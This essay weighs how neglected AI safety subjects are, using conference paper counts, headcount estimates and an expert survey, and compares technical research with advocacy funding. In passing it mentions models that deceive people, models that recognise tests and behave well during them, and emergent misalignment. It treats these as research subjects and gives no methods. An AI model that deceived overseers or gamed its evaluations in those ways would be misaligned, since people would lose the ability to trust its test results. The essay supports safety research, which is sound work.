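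The number of people working on a topic is a more misleading guide to whether to take it up when the topic is narrow. It is unusual for a broad area to get almost no effort, since many people would have had to overlook it. Narrow questions that almost nobody works on are common, because anyone can invent one, and many aren't worth pursuing. A newcomer who picks one also has to do the set-up work that *A cause can be too neglected* describes. She can usually look at earlier attempts, rival methods and the likely result of her own project, which are all better guides than the number of people.

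The researcher may not want to look very hard. David Althaus, who agreed with Levin, warned that neglected topics tend to be more intellectually interesting, especially to people with a contrarian streak, and that they offer hope of an outsized impact. He thought he had probably spent too much time on such topics himself, including the creation of universes in a laboratory.

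## Crowded and neglected questions within AI safety

AI safety is now a broad field too, so its overall size is a poor guide to how much attention any one question within it gets, just as the size of AI research is a poor guide to how much attention safety gets. In the 2026 conference study, the six largest of 17 subjects account for 89% of the 2,328 safety papers.

| Subject | What researchers do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
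|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to act as their developers intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models reliable when someone alters their inputs to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily judge | 164 |
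| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help with serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch what models do and how they reason while in use | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when several AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed agents | 27 |
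| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Create misbehaving models on purpose in order to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could contribute to biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

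Interpretability has 19 times as many papers as scheming and deception, and more than 300 times as many as AI welfare.

### What the low counts leave out

Some of these subjects are less neglected than they look. The nine papers on control come from eight years of conferences, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which also includes preprints and blog posts, lists 22 pieces of work on control from roughly one year. AI policy researchers presumably also publish most of their work outside these conferences, and some findings about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

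Small counts are also sensitive to how the study sorted papers. It assigned each paper to one subject, so a paper on detecting lies by looking inside a model could count as interpretability rather than deception. If 5% of the interpretability papers belonged under deception, the count for deception would roughly double.

Total paper counts are a poor guide to how many people now work on newer subjects, because new subjects start near zero. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and the number of papers on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities then grew from almost none. The totals do show that little work has accumulated on the newer subjects, which matters for judging diminishing returns.

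Arb Research also estimated how many people work on each research agenda, meaning a group of projects with similar methods, aims or leaders. Its estimates were 100–200 full-time equivalents for reverse-engineering models, 30–60 for tests for scheming, 5–50 for control and three for one mathematical theory of agents. The totals were roughly 400–900 people for its 14 interpretability agendas and 70–190 for its three agendas on testing for deception, scheming and deliberate underperformance. These totals may count people more than once, because the same person can appear under several agendas, but they suggest that interpretability has about five times as many people as deception, rather than the 19 times that the conference papers imply.

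These estimates are rough, as the word "shallow" in the title indicates. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the topics. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, complained that the entry on its work gave nonexistent titles for three papers and cited a nonexistent critique. Such mistakes are probably most common in entries on topics that few readers know well, and those topics are often the ones that look neglected.

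Some subjects may also deserve little research. Whether two papers on AI welfare are too few depends mostly on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, which counting papers cannot settle. In a 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens chose not to prioritise the welfare of digital minds because he saw no way to solve such problems before transformative AI arrives and found their importance hard to weigh.

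He did choose another small subject, making transformative AI go well for animals. His "extremely basic" argument is that AI that does what people want might still have a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals, while work on preventing this gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. But this comparison works only if a bad outcome for animals would be about as bad as the outcomes AI safety tries to prevent, and about as easy to make less likely. The small budget is a reason to investigate both conditions, which are much harder to check than the budget.

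### Which subjects experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the value of research areas directly. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written relevant papers, to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the areas they knew from a list of 105 and rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

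The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million in funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25, dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, and ranked the other 76.

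This definition of tractability concerns a fixed sum rather than a percentage increase in effort, so the raters should already have given crowded areas lower scores. Multiplying the survey's scores by neglectedness would count the crowding twice. The scores also measure how strongly people agreed with a statement, so an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 10.

The table sets the effort on some of the subjects beside the ranks of the closest areas in the survey.

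| Subject | Conference papers | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 100–200 on reverse engineering alone | 13th for checking and applying methods; 60th for analysing a model's internal features and circuits |
| Alignment training | 457 | Over 500 | 69th for training with feedback from AI |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | No estimate | 65th |
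| Monitoring | 53 | 10–100 on models' written reasoning | 4th |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 20–25 on theory and tools | 7th for tests; 8th for security |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 30–60 on tests for scheming | 3rd |
| Agent foundations | 27 | No estimate | 53rd for decision theory; 59th for embedded agency |
| Control | 9 | 5–50 | 15th |

Deception, monitoring, multi-agent safety and control all rank high but have received little work. They are the best candidates for neglected questions within safety, although the evidence is better for some than for others.

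Only four people rated tests for deception. If one of them had scored both statements two points lower, the area would have fallen from third to joint 20th. The result for monitoring is more reliable, because nine people rated it and they mostly agreed. Work on deception also has indirect support from the rating for finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. That area came sixth and had the most raters, 16, who agreed more closely than the raters of any other area.

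AI control may already be becoming less neglected. Redwood Research, which developed much of the subject, has a large new grant, so the 2025 headcount could soon greatly understate the number of people working on it.

Agent foundations has few papers and ranks low. Ten people rated decision theory and 11 rated embedded agency, which studies how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. They had chosen these areas as ones they knew, so unfamiliarity with the work probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage, but embedded agency also scored only 3.55 for importance, compared with 4.75 for tests of deception. A researcher might reasonably disagree with 11 people, but would need a better reason than the small number of papers.

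A large count can also mislead. Interpretability is the most crowded subject, but it could still contain a neglected question. Checking whether interpretability methods work, and applying them to real problems, ranked 13th, while analysing features and circuits ranked 60th. The raters disagreed more about features and circuits than about almost any other area, and some strongly supported that work despite its low average.

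A more recent list of priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), overlaps with the survey. It reports the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who emphasise misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download and modify, and ways to test and control AI systems that resist oversight. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence that they are safe.

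Of these priorities, the safety of downloadable models seems to have received especially little work. Arb Research lists five pieces of work from one year on reducing harm from these models, compared with 44 on sparse coding, a single interpretability technique. But the Singapore list isn't ranked, and a document that over 100 people can support will tend to favor subjects they have all heard of. The list is therefore more useful for checking a question someone already has in mind than for finding one that nobody has noticed.

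Some important areas are also a poor fit for a newcomer. In the survey, controlling who can access an AI system scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. AI security company Irregular's agenda, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, also reports that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. These tend to need governments or large institutions, so a researcher can't reorganise security at a large AI company alone, though she could contribute to a shared test. The most cost-effective priorities are basics such as shared resources and procedures for responding to incidents.

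### Research or advocacy

Dickens thinks the larger gap lies outside technical research. A safety method prevents harm only if companies use it, and he argues that too few people work on persuading governments to require such methods. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. In its summary for his review, Rethink Priorities puts funding for carrying out safety ideas at less than 10% of funding for research.

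He admits that he made no serious attempt to measure spending on research and advocacy. He also spent only three months on the review and has no background in policy. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

His reasons for leaving out technical research are weaker than his reasons for supporting advocacy. He accepts that some technical areas may be underfunded, but says he isn't well placed to identify them and many funders are already looking. That is a sensible way to divide up the work, but it doesn't show that a particular technical question is less neglected than advocacy, just as the size of AI research doesn't show that safety is crowded.

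The case for technical work is strongest where nobody yet has a method that a law could require. Casper and Mindermann say that current science doesn't adequately cover some severe risks. A law that made companies test for deception would achieve little if models could recognise the test and behave well during it. By contrast, Casper and Mindermann describe the science on images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and see standards and adoption as the main obstacles. Advocacy is probably more useful than research on that problem.

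Dickens could reply that governments don't need a reliable test to stop companies from building more dangerous systems. He favors a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, partly because he thinks researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment. But governments would have to check that companies were obeying the moratorium, which raises its own technical questions.

Advocacy could also fail or do harm. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Dickens takes this as a sign that success is within reach, and notes that the public supports regulation. He concedes that some earlier advocacy backfired, because telling people that AI would be important encouraged them to build it. His research on protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, but he has no direct evidence about quieter methods such as talking to legislators. Some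 people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why. That disagreement matters more than the funding ratio, because harmful work shouldn't be funded even if it is neglected.

In 2026 the debate turned to what Anthropic's staff should do with their new wealth. One comparison was between the more than $100 million that large technology companies spent lobbying the US government in 2025 and the $310,000 spent by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. That ratio of more than 300 to one overstates the gap, because the companies lobby on many subjects besides AI safety and the smaller figure covers only one organisation. OpenAI alone spent about $3 million, and Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for safety laws.

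Money spent opposing safety laws makes it harder for advocates of those laws to succeed, so in the formula it affects tractability rather than neglectedness. Another dollar for advocates might do more good when they are badly outspent, or it might make no difference.

Tax rules help explain why advocacy gets less funding. In the United States, donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to groups that may lobby without limit. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs her $659,000. She could instead give that $659,000 to a lobbying group, but the lobbying would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Private foundations face further legal restrictions, and some large funders worry about their reputations, so individual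 donors can fund advocacy that institutions often can't or won't.

It is unclear how much of the new money will reach advocates. *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* (2026), from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which will hold 5% of the company's shares, will not pay for political donations or lobbying. Staff can choose their own causes. *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, from UA.News, relays TechCrunch's finding, based on interviews, that the money is likely to go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism. If research gets most of it, advocacy will become more neglected relative to research, even if its own budget grows.

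Job seekers may find it harder than donors to respond to this gap. In the 2026 discussion, someone with five or six years of lobbying and advocacy experience wrote that they had spent 6–12 months looking for an AI safety role in the UK and had seen only one or two. Until donors fund more jobs, a skilled lobbyist may have to start an organisation or work on something else.

### How far to subdivide

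Dividing safety into smaller questions can reveal much larger differences in the ratio of value to effort. If safety holds 40% of the value at stake in AI research, its ratio is 9.5 for all papers since 2019, as before. If deception holds a tenth of safety's value, its ratio within safety is about 6.8, because it has only about 1.5% of the safety papers. The product of the two ratios implies that a researcher who studies deception would do about 65 times as much good as one who chooses an AI research topic at random.

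That figure depends on the guess that deception accounts for a tenth of safety's value. If the share could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the ratio could range from about 20 to 200, before allowing for doubt about the 40%. Each further division adds another guess, usually with less evidence behind it.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem. Its 546 assessments were spread over 105 areas, an average of about five each, so 29 areas had too few to rank, including every area in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Dividing those areas further would have left even fewer raters for each.

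Narrow assessments also go out of date sooner. In early 2025, testing whether AI can automate AI research was one of the areas with too few ratings. By July 2026, the Singapore list's priorities included measures of that automation. Another example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Arb Research's 2025 review describes this as a new agenda and lists 17 pieces of work on it.

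Employers can change direction as well. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on supervising AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A researcher who could run careful experiments on models would have found it easier to move to another subject than one who knew only the team's own methods.

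Benjamin Todd's point that the best solutions change faster than the best causes also applies within AI safety. A researcher can write a paper on a very specific question, such as whether one monitoring method catches one kind of deception, because they can choose another question afterwards. A funder can reasonably give a two-year grant for work on monitoring if it checks again who else is working on it before renewing. A doctoral student commits for longer, so she would probably do better to learn methods that are useful for monitoring, control and tests of deception than to specialize in whichever of them has the fewest papers this year.
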